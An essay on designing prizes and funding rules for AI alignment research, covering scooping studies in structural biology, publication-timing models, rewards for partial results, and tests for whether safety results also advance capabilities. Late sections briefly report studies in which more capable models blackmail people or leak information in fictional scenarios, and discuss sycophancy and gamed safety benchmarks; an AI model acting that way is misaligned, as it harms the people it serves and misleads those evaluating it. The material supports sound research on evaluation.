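Scientists say that a rival who publishes first has scooped them. The harm is hard to measure because scooped teams often abandon their projects and leave no record. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoided this problem by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these biologists to deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time the paper appears.

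Hill and Stein looked for cases where two or more teams had deposited the same or a very similar structure before any of them became public. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. All the teams in a race had essentially finished their work, so differences in their later success should mostly reflect the order of release. The winners had slightly stronger track records, but adjusting for that barely changed the results.

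Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations over five years and were 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. In a typical race, the winner got about 56% of the two papers' citations and the loser 44%, far from winner-takes-all. Most of the citation gap came from where the papers appeared. When both teams published, the gap was 16% overall but 4% between papers in the same journal.

Over the next five years, the later work of scooped novices received 34% fewer citations than that of novices on winning teams, while the gap for veterans was 16%. Reputation could even outweigh being first, since a little-known lab that beat a well-known one still received only 46% of the citations.

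Structural biologists seem to overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the citations they would lose. The 822 who answered a survey put the chance that a rival would scoop them between submission and publication at 27%, and the resulting loss of citations at 59%. The archive's records suggest 3% and 21%. Even in the races most like the one the survey described, the figures were 8% and about 14%. Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists "think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not."

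These numbers may not apply to alignment research. Hill and Stein point out that a second experiment has some value as a replication, so a scooped team in an experimental field may get more attention than one in pure mathematics. By that reasoning, a researcher scooped on a theorem about corrigibility might lose more than 21%, while a team scooped on an independent test of a safeguard might lose less.

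### When to publish

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, two researchers each have an idea at a random time, keep it secret and decide how long to develop it. Only the first to publish gets any credit. More work makes a better paper, but neither researcher knows whether the other is about to publish. Each should publish once a little more work would raise the paper's value by a smaller percentage than the chance that the other publishes first in that time.

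A small model illustrates the trade-off. Let the quality of a paper after t years of work be 1 − e^(−t), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1. A rival publishes at rate 1, meaning after a year on average, with the same risk in every month. The author picks a publication date at the start and keeps to it even if the rival gets there first, in which case the author receives only a share s of the credit. If q is the paper's quality on that date, the chance that the rival has already published also happens to equal q, so:

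expected credit = q × (1 − q) + s × q × q = q − (1 − s)q²

For s below 0.5, this is highest when q = 1/(2(1 − s)). A sponsor could set s by dividing a prize between the winner and the runner-up.

| Share kept if scooped (s) | Equivalent split of a $100,000 prize | Author publishes after | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 and nothing | 8 months | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | $80,000 and $20,000 | 13 months | 0.67 |
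| 0.4 | $71,000 and $29,000 | 21 months | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | $67,000 and $33,000 | Never | Keeps rising towards 1 |

Some protection for the runner-up improves the paper, but too much removes the urgency to finish it. At s = 0.5 the author never gains by stopping, because another month of work always adds more to expected credit than it takes away. In practice people have other reasons to finish. For example, an author who discounts later rewards at 10% a year would stop after about 18 months even at s = 0.5, with a paper of quality 0.78.

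The 21% citation loss that Hill and Stein measured corresponds to an s of 0.79, at which a patient author in this model would feel no pressure. The 59% loss that scientists expected corresponds to 0.41, at which the author stops at a quality of about 0.85. Exaggerated fears may therefore account for some of the rush, and telling people the real figures would be an easy way to reduce it. But citations don't measure everything at stake, such as a job that goes to the winner.

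Bobtcheff and colleagues also show that a field can publish worse work as its researchers get better at finding ideas, because each faces a greater risk that a rival will publish first. In the small model with s = 0, doubling the rival's rate cuts quality from 0.50 to 0.33. If researchers could also develop their ideas twice as fast, they would again publish at a quality of 0.50, after half the original development time. AI tools may speed up both finding and developing ideas in alignment research, so their effect on quality depends on which they speed up more.

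### Important projects and hasty work

Hill and Stein tested a similar theory in a second study of structural biology, *Race to the Bottom* (2025). Their model predicts that the most important projects will be the most rushed, because they attract more rivals. Importance doesn't directly make anyone hurry, because it raises the value of a better paper and the loss from being beaten to publication in the same proportion.

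To measure importance, they predicted each structure's citations from facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. To measure quality, they used the archive's technical scores, which authors cannot manipulate, such as the resolution of the data. Among the 20,434 structures in their sample, those at the 90th percentile of importance were 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the more important structures over two months sooner, and those structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

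Adjusting for the proteins' size and complexity made little difference, so the difficulty of solving important proteins doesn't seem to explain their lower-quality structures. Hill and Stein also looked at structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams tasked with solving a wide variety of structures. These groups published only about 20% of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80% for other scientists, so they had less reason to race. Quality fell less with importance in their work, as we would expect if competition was one cause of the decline.

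The most direct comparison is less convincing, because teams in known races spent about five months less on their structures but achieved almost the same quality as other teams. Hill and Stein think this is because recorded races are a poor guide to how much competition the scientists expected. They therefore used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than other proteins. The extra competition was associated with about two months' less work and a 0.2 standard deviation drop in quality. This result depends on human proteins not being harder to solve well for some other reason, which the researchers could only partly check.

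They also ran an experiment, asking 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told to expect a rival planned to spend 11 months finishing it, compared with 17 months for those told not to expect one. Yet the first group's score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. A survey of researchers in other fields gave broadly similar results, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted completed it. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that competition shortens projects, and good but less certain evidence that it makes the results worse.

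Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5bn and $8.8bn since 1971. The top figure is probably too high, because it includes every repeated structure, as if racing had caused them all.

### Protecting the runner-up

Structural biologists once had an informal way to avoid races to publish. Growing crystals of a protein is the least predictable part of the work, and other scientists usually let whoever succeeded finish the structure without competition. This is ideal in Hill and Stein's model, because rivals are useful only while nobody knows who will succeed. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved structures became scarcer. Alignment research has few comparable milestones, and a team with promising early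 results on deception should not be able to keep everyone else off the subject.

Some journals now protect scooped authors. In 2017, *eLife*'s editors said they would not penalise a manuscript because a similar paper had come out a few weeks or months earlier, and *PLOS Biology* adopted a formal policy in 2018. Neither of Hill and Stein's studies measures whether such policies make authors slow down or do better work. But journal placement accounts for most of the citation loss, so protection could help a lot if the most prestigious journals offered it. They seem reluctant at present, since 90% of the scooped papers that appeared in journals such as *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell* were already under review when the rival's paper came out. Many alignment researchers post their work online without any editor, so a prize sponsor would have to write its own protection into the rules.

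A sponsor could also give joint credit to everyone who publishes within a fixed window. A one-month window would mostly formalise what readers of structural biology already do. Hill and Stein found no difference in citations between projects released within a month of each other, but a gap of about 50% when the second came eight months later. Part of that gap may reflect which teams chose to delay.

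A short window may not improve the work either. In the small model, suppose everyone who publishes within the window gets full credit and anyone later gets nothing. If the window is shorter than about eight months, the author still publishes after eight months, with a quality of 0.50, because the window raises the chance of getting credit but each extra month of work still reduces that chance by the same percentage. With a 12-month window, the author would work for 12 months and reach a quality of 0.63.

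But a real author can react to events. With a guaranteed window, the best plan may be to keep working until a rival publishes, then submit before the window closes. Two patient teams could wait for each other indefinitely. Someone who had done no work could also copy the first paper. The sponsor would need proof, such as a dated but unpublished record, that the second team already had its result when the first paper appeared.

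For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the experiment and agrees in principle to publish whatever the results show. This counters the preference for positive findings. Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* lists that preference, along with priority, among the scientific norms that can do harm. The agreement would also protect authors from being scooped if the journal kept it after a rival published. The format suits a planned test of a safeguard, where a negative result matters as much as a positive one, but not a theorem, because nobody can describe a proof in detail before finding it.

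Finally, a sponsor could pay for replication. It should pay the same for a refutation as for a confirmation, or replicators will have a reason to find what the sponsor wants. It should also distinguish runners-up, who were already working on the problem, from replicators, who start from the published paper. Promising money to runners-up reduces the first team's fear of losing the race. Paying replicators doesn't reduce that fear, but it makes a careless team more likely to face an embarrassing refutation. The structural genomics groups are the nearest thing to evidence for this kind of funding, and their example supports paying salaries more than awarding prizes, because their researchers did not depend on being first.

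### Two proofs within four hours

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1979. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that the permanent differs from the determinant only in its plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but Valiant conjectured that no similarly quick method exists for the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

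Anthropic published its VP ≠ VNP proof 3 hours and 47 minutes before OpenAI published its own, according to the Chinese news report *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (凤凰网, 2026). Anthropic's 70-page paper came with 73,000 lines of Lean code, and OpenAI's came with about 440,000. Zhang (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. The Czech site Root.cz describes them as independent work in *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

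Under a strict priority rule, Anthropic would get all the credit because it released its proof less than four hours before the other company. Joint credit seems fairer, because the release times don't show which company found its proof first, and a second proof by a partly different route is useful to mathematicians. Even a rule that shared credit only between results released within a day of each other would cover this case. Lean checked both proofs, so an author in a hurry would have been more likely to publish a bad explanation than a false theorem. There is no comparable check for errors in a hurried experiment on an AI safeguard.

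An earlier case is harder. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #170* reports that after OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry, Anthropic's Levent Alpöge found that the company's Mythos model could also solve the problem, sometimes with a different argument. But Alpöge already knew that somebody had solved it, which is a useful hint even to people who haven't read the solution. If leading AI companies have models of similar ability, the first announcement may often lead to a second within days. A window based only on publication dates would treat these follow-ups as simultaneous discoveries. The sponsor could still pay for a new argument, but should not call the result a tie.

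### When a developer acts on the claim

In *Priority of discovery in the life sciences*, Vale and Hyman separate two steps in establishing priority. The first is disclosure, when a scientist makes a result public on a definite date. The second is validation, when other scientists decide whether the result is correct and important, which can take much longer. In the meantime, a false claim about a protein wastes money, but most people outside the field never notice. In AI, a developer might release a model to millions of people because a new, unvalidated paper appears to show that a safeguard works.

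Suppose a developer will release its model as soon as such a paper appears. The result has a 30% chance of being wrong, and two more months of tests would cut that to 10%. If the developer relies on a false result, the public suffers $50m of harm, so publishing now adds $10m to the expected harm. If having the model two months earlier is worth $4m to its users, the authors should wait. But if a rival publishes at the rate in the small model, waiting gives the authors a 15% chance of losing the race, and they bear none of the $10m.

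Publishing early may do more good than harm if the developer is going to release the model anyway. A safeguard with a 70% chance of working is then better than none, as long as the developer doesn't drop other precautions because of it. Evidence that a safeguard already in use has failed is also usually worth sharing quickly, at least with the developer, because leaving people exposed is usually worse than delaying a product over a false alarm. A funder could therefore reward speed in reporting reproducible failures, but not in announcing that a system is safe.

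Developers could agree not to rely on a result until a second team had reproduced it, while authors could still claim priority from the day they disclosed it. This would work better than asking every author to resist the pressure to publish, because only a few companies would have to change. A funder should choose the second team and pay it in advance, so that neither the authors nor the developer can pick a friendly one. The team needs access to suitable models and computing power before the paper appears, because a developer with a product to sell is unlikely to wait years for someone to volunteer to reproduce the result.

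## Paying for partial results

A single prize for the first complete solution gives the leading team a reason to hide its progress. Scientists often keep secrets even when no prize is at stake. *Sharing in Science*, in *American Scientist*, reports a survey in which about 30% of scientists said they had withheld unpublished results from other academics within the past three years. Their most common reason was to protect their own or their students' chance to publish.

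### A race with two steps

Suppose two equally good teams compete for one prize, and the problem has two steps that they must solve in order. Each team finishes a step at rate μ, meaning after 1/μ years on average, with the same chance in every month. One team has just finished the first step. If it publishes, both teams work on the second step and each wins half the time. If it hides the step, half the time it finishes the second step before the rival finishes the first. Otherwise the rival draws level, and the leader still wins half of those races. Its chance of winning is therefore:

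1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

Secrecy also delays the solution. If the leader shares the first step, both teams work on the second, and one of them finishes it after an average of 0.5/μ years. If the leader hides the first step, the next success also takes an average of 0.5/μ years, but half the time it is the rival completing the first step, and the solution takes another 0.5/μ on average, which brings the overall average to 0.75/μ. If a step takes one team an average of two years, secrecy lengthens the average wait for the solution from one year to eighteen months.

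Sharing therefore costs the leader an average of a quarter of the final prize, F. A payment of F/4 for the first step would make up for this if hiding the step meant losing the payment. But a team can usually hide a step and claim the payment later. Let S be the payment to whoever publishes the first step first, and suppose the rival publishes as soon as it can:

expected winnings from sharing = S + F/2; from hiding = S/2 + 3F/4

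A team that hides its first step still collects S half the time, so sharing pays only if S is at least F/2. With a final prize of $100,000, the sponsor has to offer $50,000 for the first step, rather than $25,000. The sponsor could refuse to pay for a first step submitted with the full solution, but a team could publish the step, wait a week and then submit the solution it already had.

### Rewards in proportion to difficulty

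Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016), in *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, prove a more general rule for any number of teams and steps. Suppose the steps form a chain and some teams are faster than others at everything. If the other teams share, a team does best to share too, provided each step pays at least a fraction α of what every later step pays, per month of expected work. Here α is the fastest team's share of all the teams' combined ability. For two equal teams α is a half, and for ten it is a tenth. If one AI company had 80% of the ability, α would be 0.8.

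A sponsor can meet this condition by paying for each step in proportion to the time it should take. The estimates need not be exact. With two equal teams, each estimate can be off by up to a third in either direction. The estimates must be more accurate when a project branches into steps that people can tackle in different orders. The sponsor must then pay at least as much per month of work for an earlier step as for any step that depends on it.

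Banerjee and colleagues do not rule out equilibria other than sharing when there are more than two teams, so teams that expect others to hide their work might still hide their own. They show that proportional rewards make sharing the only equilibrium on a chain if some teams commit to sharing beforehand and their combined ability at least matches that of any single team. The Polymath project, in which mathematicians attack problems in public online discussions, began with a core group that made such a commitment. An alignment funder could create a similar group with grants that require prompt publication.

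Rewards for steps can also draw every team to the same step. Suppose ten specialists face ten separate problems, and each needs a year on average to solve the one in their specialty and nine years to solve any other. Solving all ten takes them five years on average if they all work on one problem at a time, but less than three if each works on the problem in their specialty.

*Is a bird in the hand worth two in the bush?* (Boyer, 2013) reaches much the same threshold with a different model. If all the steps are equally hard and equally valuable, even a selfish scientist does better to publish each one immediately than to save them all for the end. With two hard steps, the scientist does better to hide the first if the second is worth more than about twice as much or is more than about twice as easy. An easier second step could be a simple experiment that follows a hard theoretical idea in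 alignment.

Boyer's example is the laser. Arthur Schawlow and Charles Townes published their design for a laser in 1958, before building one. They won a patent and became famous, but they also started a race to build the device, and Theodore Maiman won it in 1960. Boyer thinks publishing was best for science as a whole but finds it hard to say whether it was best for Schawlow and Townes.

Some teams may share partial results to make rivals give up. In *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, Gill models a company that does this with a promising result but may keep a very good one secret. A flat payment for partial results might therefore attract middling ones and miss the best.

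### When a hidden contest works better

A sponsor sometimes does better by not telling contestants how their rivals are doing. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study problems that may have no solution. In their model, the organiser sees each success and decides whether to announce it. A rival's failure discourages contestants because it suggests that the goal may be impossible.

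Suppose two teams compete for $1m over two years. The problem has a 50% chance of being solvable, and if it is, a team that works for a year has a 50% chance of solving it. A year's work costs $90,000. In a public contest where the first success takes the prize, both teams work in the first year. If both fail, the chance that the problem is solvable falls to 20%. Another year's work would then earn each team an average of only $75,000, allowing for a possible tie, so both teams quit.

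Now suppose the organiser announces nothing until the end and splits the prize equally among the teams that succeed. A team that fails in the first year does not know how its rival did. It puts the chance that the problem is soluble at one in three and expects an average share of $625,000 if it succeeds. Another year's work is worth about $104,000 in expected prize money, so the team continues. The chance of at least one solution rises from 37.5% to 46.9%.

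Neither change works alone. If the organiser hides the results but still pays only the first success, the second year is worth just $62,500, because the rival may already have won. If the organiser splits the prize but announces the results, two failures are as discouraging as before.

Halac and colleagues find that hidden equal sharing is best if a team would keep working even if it knew all its rivals had succeeded. The public contest is best if a team would quit on learning that a single rival had succeeded. The hidden contest also wastes work, because a team may carry on after the other has solved the problem. In the example, it raises research costs by an average of $135,000 and the chance of success by 9.4 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if a solution is worth more than $1.44m.

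This kind of contest could suit a specific alignment goal that may be impossible, if a solution would be worth much more than the prize. But the model has only one step, so contestants in it have no reason to hide useful intermediate results. The organiser would also have to keep a working safeguard secret until the deadline, or share it only with developers who could keep it secret.

### Netflix's yearly awards

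In October 2006 Netflix offered $1m for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. It also offered a $50,000 Progress Prize each year for the best entry, as long as its error was at least 1% below the previous winner's (Netflix, 2006). The winners had to license their method to Netflix and describe it in enough detail for another specialist to reproduce the results. Netflix published the description but not the source code.

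Three researchers at AT&T Labs won the first award with an improvement of 8.43%, just ahead of a rival's 8.38%. They had been saving their best entry "for a rainy day", according to *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), which they wrote with a colleague from Netflix. They submitted it the day before the deadline, after two rival teams had merged and moved into second place. The award led them to reveal the improvement, but its yearly deadline gave them little reason to do so sooner.

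The AT&T researchers then teamed up with two people from another company. KDnuggets' *Netflix Progress Prize 2008 awarded to team BellKor in BigChaos* (2008) reports that together they reached a 9.44% improvement over Netflix's program and described their system in two papers. Both awards were the same size, although the first winners had improved on the program by 8.43% and the second added only about one percentage point. A fixed price per point would have paid the first winners about eight times as much as the second, but equal awards may have been sensible because Bell and colleagues found each advance harder than the last.

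Each yearly award was only 5% of the final prize, far below the 50% that the two-step race requires. Yet contestants shared a lot. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) describes teams exchanging methods on the forum and calls the need for collaboration one of the contest's main lessons. Academic credit probably helped, since KDnuggets (2007) notes the first winners had already published several papers on their approach. It is hard to say how much of the sharing the awards caused, because there is no similar contest without yearly awards to compare with.

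### Pricing a failure, a counterexample or a dataset

Few alignment problems have a single score for measuring progress, as the Netflix Prize did. Partial results in alignment include negative results, counterexamples to proposed methods, clearer statements of a problem, and datasets. Delaney would also pay for promising failures, and ARC's contest on latent knowledge paid for incomplete proposals.

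A team can keep a lead by hiding a negative result, just as it can by hiding the first step in the race, because it can move on while its rivals repeat the failure. Suppose it costs $60,000 to test a way of detecting deception, and four other teams plan to try it. If publishing the failure would persuade two of them to drop the plan, it would save $120,000. A funder should pay no more than that if saving this work is the only benefit. It must pay at least enough to cover the cost of writing up the result and to compensate the team for the lead it gives away.

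A method can fail a test because the test was careless, so a funder that pays for negative results could require the team to show first that its set-up works on an easier case where the method is known to succeed. The funder could also pay only for tests of methods that other researchers had named beforehand as worth trying, so that people don't collect money for ruling out ideas nobody believed in.

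Publishing failures may also make everyone give up too soon, as in the public contest above. If the goal is still worth pursuing, the funder could raise the prize. In that example, $1.2m would be just enough to keep both teams working for a second year. But if the teams expected the increase, one that succeeded in the first year might wait to claim the prize.

The value of a counterexample depends on who relies on the method it breaks. A funder might pay $2,000 for a flaw in an untested proposal and $50,000 for one in a safeguard that several developers use. The funder should bar the method's authors and their colleagues from claiming the prize, so that nobody profits from planting a flaw. Some counterexamples would be too dangerous to publish and need separate rules.

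Funders should pay for what a dataset adds rather than for its size. *How to Incentivize Data-Driven Collaboration Among Competing Parties* (2016) points out that data on a small, rare group of patients can be worth more than a large hospital's records. Similarly, a hundred confirmed cases of deception by AI agents in real use might be worth more than a million invented ones. A funder could measure this by training a deception detector with and without the new data and comparing the results on a hidden test.

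A clearer problem statement is much harder to price when it first appears, so most of the payment should come only after other researchers have used it.

Paying by usefulness can conflict with paying by difficulty. A funder shouldn't pay for a hard step that is useless, and paying full value for an easy but very useful step wastes money if a small reward would have been enough to get it published. For steps it can list in advance, a funder can reasonably set prices by difficulty and cap them at the expected benefit. The difficulty estimates should come from people who aren't competing, because contestants gain by exaggerating.

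### Cutting one result into ten

A fixed payment per result encourages researchers to split their work into many small results. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, analyse contests in which each accepted entry raises a public best score and becomes the starting point for everyone else. Suppose the sponsor pays $100 a point plus a $50 bonus for each accepted entry. An improvement of five points earns $550 as one entry, but $1,000 as ten entries of half a point each.

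The remedy is to drop the bonus and pay only for the rise in the score, at prices fixed in advance. Raising the score from 4 to 9 then earns the same amount however many entries or false names the researcher uses. Prices can differ from point to point. Zanolini and Le looked at 91 successive records in a public contest to train a language model faster. A fixed price per second saved would have given the first ten records 85% of the budget, while a price based on the percentage of time saved would have given them 43%, leaving much more for later contributors.

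Scores on alignment tests usually vary from run to run, so each extra slice also gives the contributor another chance of a lucky result. In one experiment, a change that only renamed a variable beat the existing program in 8 of 20 single-run comparisons. Zanolini and Le propose measuring each accepted entry again before paying, and charging a fee for every submission. In their simulation, somebody who submitted 100 useless entries made an average of $6,172 with no fee and roughly nothing with a $62 fee. Honest contributors paid about $124 in fees and earned about $1,005. But a cheat could still profit by submitting code whose scores varied more than the sponsor had allowed for.

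Papers are harder to protect because they have no score. Boyer points out that if a journal began accepting half-sized results, scientists would benefit from publishing those too. Only the work of writing, reviewing and finding papers limits how small the slices can get. At the $600 per entry estimated earlier for paid reviewers, judging ten thin papers would cost $6,000, compared with $600 for one combined paper. A funder could judge everything a team published on one question during the year as a single entry. The team could still share small findings promptly, but wouldn't earn more by splitting up its work.

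### Sharing credit along a chain

The value of a partial result may become clear only when someone builds on it. Lipton (2010) describes in *Who Gets The Credit* how the mathematician Richard Hamilton created the programme that helped solve the Poincaré conjecture. The Clay Mathematics Institute awarded its prize to Perelman, while Hamilton received other honours, including a Clay Research Award.

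Paying only for each improvement in the score can badly underpay early work. In an example from Zanolini and Le, one change improves a program by 1 point, and three later changes by other people improve it by 4 points each. Without the first change, the later ones would add only 1 point each. At $100 a point, the first contributor earns $100, despite having made 9 of the 12 later points possible.

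The sponsor could ask the later contributors whom they built on and pay the people they named. If the money came out of their own winnings, they would have a reason to name nobody. If it came from the sponsor, they could name a friend or a second account of their own. Zanolini and Le prove that when a sponsor cannot tell honest credit from fake credit, a rule that neither rewards fakes nor punishes honesty can pay no more for credit than lying costs, which means nothing at all if lying is free. Alignment funders can rule out second accounts by checking who people are, but friends could still name each other as a favour.

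They also propose a royalty that does not depend on anyone's word. The sponsor scores the program with both changes, with each one alone, and with neither, to measure how much more the changes improve the score together than the sum of their separate improvements. It then transfers half of that extra gain from the later contributor to the earlier one. In the example, each of the three later contributors passes on $150 and keeps $250, and the first contributor ends up with $550.

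The royalty works only if the sponsor can remove the earlier change and still run the rest. Zanolini and Le tried removing the earlier person's work from 24 pairs of computer-checked proofs, and none of the later proofs could be rebuilt without it. The royalty might suit a monitor made of separate parts or a detector trained on several datasets, but it would not suit a theorem that relies on an earlier definition.

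For theorems, a funder will probably need judges. It could reserve a fixed part of the final prize for the judges to award to earlier contributors, with any remainder returning to the fund. The winners would then receive the same amount whomever they credited, so they would have no financial reason to leave people out. In the two-step race, sharing is worthwhile only if at least a third of the total money goes to the first step, or $50,000 out of $150,000. Only work that was public before the winners finished should qualify, or a team could hide its first step and still collect the reserved money.

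## Testing whether a safety result also advances capabilities

If a step in alignment research also makes AI systems more powerful, paying researchers to share it promptly can help spread a capability advance. A funder could refuse to pay for such steps, but it would first have to recognise them, and researchers still disagree about the best-known case.

### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Paul Christiano helped develop the method at OpenAI from 2017 as alignment work. He thought researchers had to get this basic step working before testing more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. In late 2022 OpenAI released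 ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

Christiano defends the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argues that developers could have made nearly as good a product by training models to imitate good dialogues, and that somebody would have used human feedback eventually. His "wild guess" is that his work on feedback and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over about three years and brought powerful AI a few days closer.

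Oliver Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought training on human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had led to about $10bn of extra investment in AI. He added that no other company focused on capabilities had set up this kind of training, except Anthropic, which had some of the same staff. Christiano replied that ChatGPT was also easier to use, that OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and that the public hadn't noticed how much models had improved.

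The gap between Habryka and Christiano narrowed once they compared figures. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200bn to $500bn, so $10bn would be a 2 to 5% increase. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka still expected a larger effect, because he thought the $10bn went more directly into building general AI than most investment did.

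Two comparisons might have shown whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also advanced capabilities, but neither was conclusive. OpenAI had released one version of GPT-3.5 without full reinforcement learning and a later version with it. Christiano thought the improvement was real but modest, and other commenters pointed out that OpenAI might have changed other things too. Microsoft's Bing chatbot apparently launched without RLHF and behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable, but the claim about its training was an outsider's guess.

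Training on human feedback probably made chatbots more useful, but people dispute how much sooner the method arrived because alignment researchers worked on it. One commenter argued that if others would have done the work anyway, Christiano's contribution must have been neutral. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters. That seems right, but it applies to the harm as well as the benefit. If others would have developed the method a year later, its funders brought both forward by a year.

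A funder could also have missed the spillover by using the wrong measure of capability. One common measure, pretraining loss, shows how well a model compresses text after the first stage of its training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage, which teaches models to write code and be helpful. Training from human feedback would therefore have shown no capability spillover by that measure.

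### Safety scores that rise with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and other researchers led by the Center for AI Safety tested whether models do better on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. They combined each of 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary capability tests into a single score, which captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

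| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, for research on supervising AI | 89% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33% |
| GCG | Resistance to automated attacks on the model's safeguards | −28% |
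| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |
| WMDP (chemical) | Little knowledge useful for chemical weapons | −81% |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure TruthfulQA was as much a capability test as they were. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. They called presenting capability gains as safety progress "safetywashing", and named grant applications as one cause, because researchers may describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win funding. A large prize would give researchers more reason to do this.

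Even the choice of formula can affect how closely a safety measure tracks capabilities. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Across chat models, one standard measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a general knowledge test. The Brier score also improves when a model is right more often. Another measure of calibration had a correlation of only 20.1%.

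These correlations show how easily a more capable model could be mistaken for a safer one on a given benchmark, but a funder needs to know whether a particular method makes models more capable. A researcher might raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making the model more capable. Another might reduce sycophancy, which gets worse as models become more capable, with a method that also makes training much cheaper.

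Later studies agree that some safety benchmarks mostly measure capability, but they find no general rule. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The accuracy score from one popular bias test correlated more strongly with reasoning ability than with other bias tests. Different benchmarks for the same safety property often ranked the models differently, so an entrant who could choose the benchmark might find one that favoured almost any method.

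Results conflict on whether more capable AI agents are safer. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), more capable computer-using agents generally behaved more safely. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), moving from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised the capability score by 0.71 points but lowered the safety score by 0.09.

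The choice of models explains some of the disagreement. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44 across 21 models, but only −0.16 across 40. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared when they used 18 models instead of seven. A sponsor who estimates such a relationship from a few models could easily get it wrong.

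### Paying only for the unexplained gain

A sponsor could turn these correlations into a screening rule that pays only for safety gains that capability does not explain. It would first use existing models to estimate b, the number of safety points that usually come with one extra point of capability. It would then test the same model before and after applying the entrant's method:

adjusted gain = change in safety − b × change in capability

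Suppose b is 0.5 and the sponsor pays $10,000 per adjusted point. The original model scores 60 for capability and 50 for safety.

| Entry | Capability | Safety | Adjusted gain | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty training | 60 | 58 | 8 | $80,000 |
| Longer training on ordinary text | 70 | 57 | 2 | $20,000 |
| Efficient training that also makes the model easier to steer | 70 | 65 | 10 | $100,000 |
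| Deliberate damage to the model | 50 | 50 | 5 | $50,000 |

The rule rightly pays little for longer training, because most of that safety gain came from capability. But it pays the most for the efficient training method, which is a capability advance. The adjustment stops researchers from passing off capability gains as safety gains, but it doesn't penalize them for advancing capabilities. It also pays $50,000 for damaging a model without making it any safer, because a weaker model would normally score worse on safety.

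In this example, the sponsor can solve both problems by rejecting any method that changes capability by more than two points in either direction. Only the honesty training would then qualify. This limit also makes the estimate of b much less important. If the true value were 1 instead of 0.5, the adjusted gain would change by at most one point, or $10,000.

A two-point rise in a capability score may still mean different things for different models. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a forum post, argues that the intervals on capability scales depend on modelling assumptions, so equal rises in score need not reflect equal rises in ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how to place many models on a single scale, which makes them easier to compare, but the objection still applies. A sponsor should therefore set the limit for a particular model.

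Entrants could still game the rule. They could submit a weakened version of a method and publish the full version after collecting the prize, or test the method on a small model if the capability gain appears only in large ones. The sponsor could defend against both by paying an independent team to get as much capability as possible out of the method, on models of several sizes, though that might cost more than the prize.

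Entrants could also game the safety score. On R-Judge, which asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents at work, Wang and colleagues found that always answering "unsafe" would score 0.690 on the main measure. Five of the 21 models they tested scored lower, although all of them could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. On the AgentHarm benchmark, a failed attempt at a harmful task counts as safe. An entrant could therefore win by making a model worse at using tools, and a capability test based on exam questions might not reveal the damage. Giving the model harmless tasks that need the same tools would help to catch this.

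### The clauses funders have written

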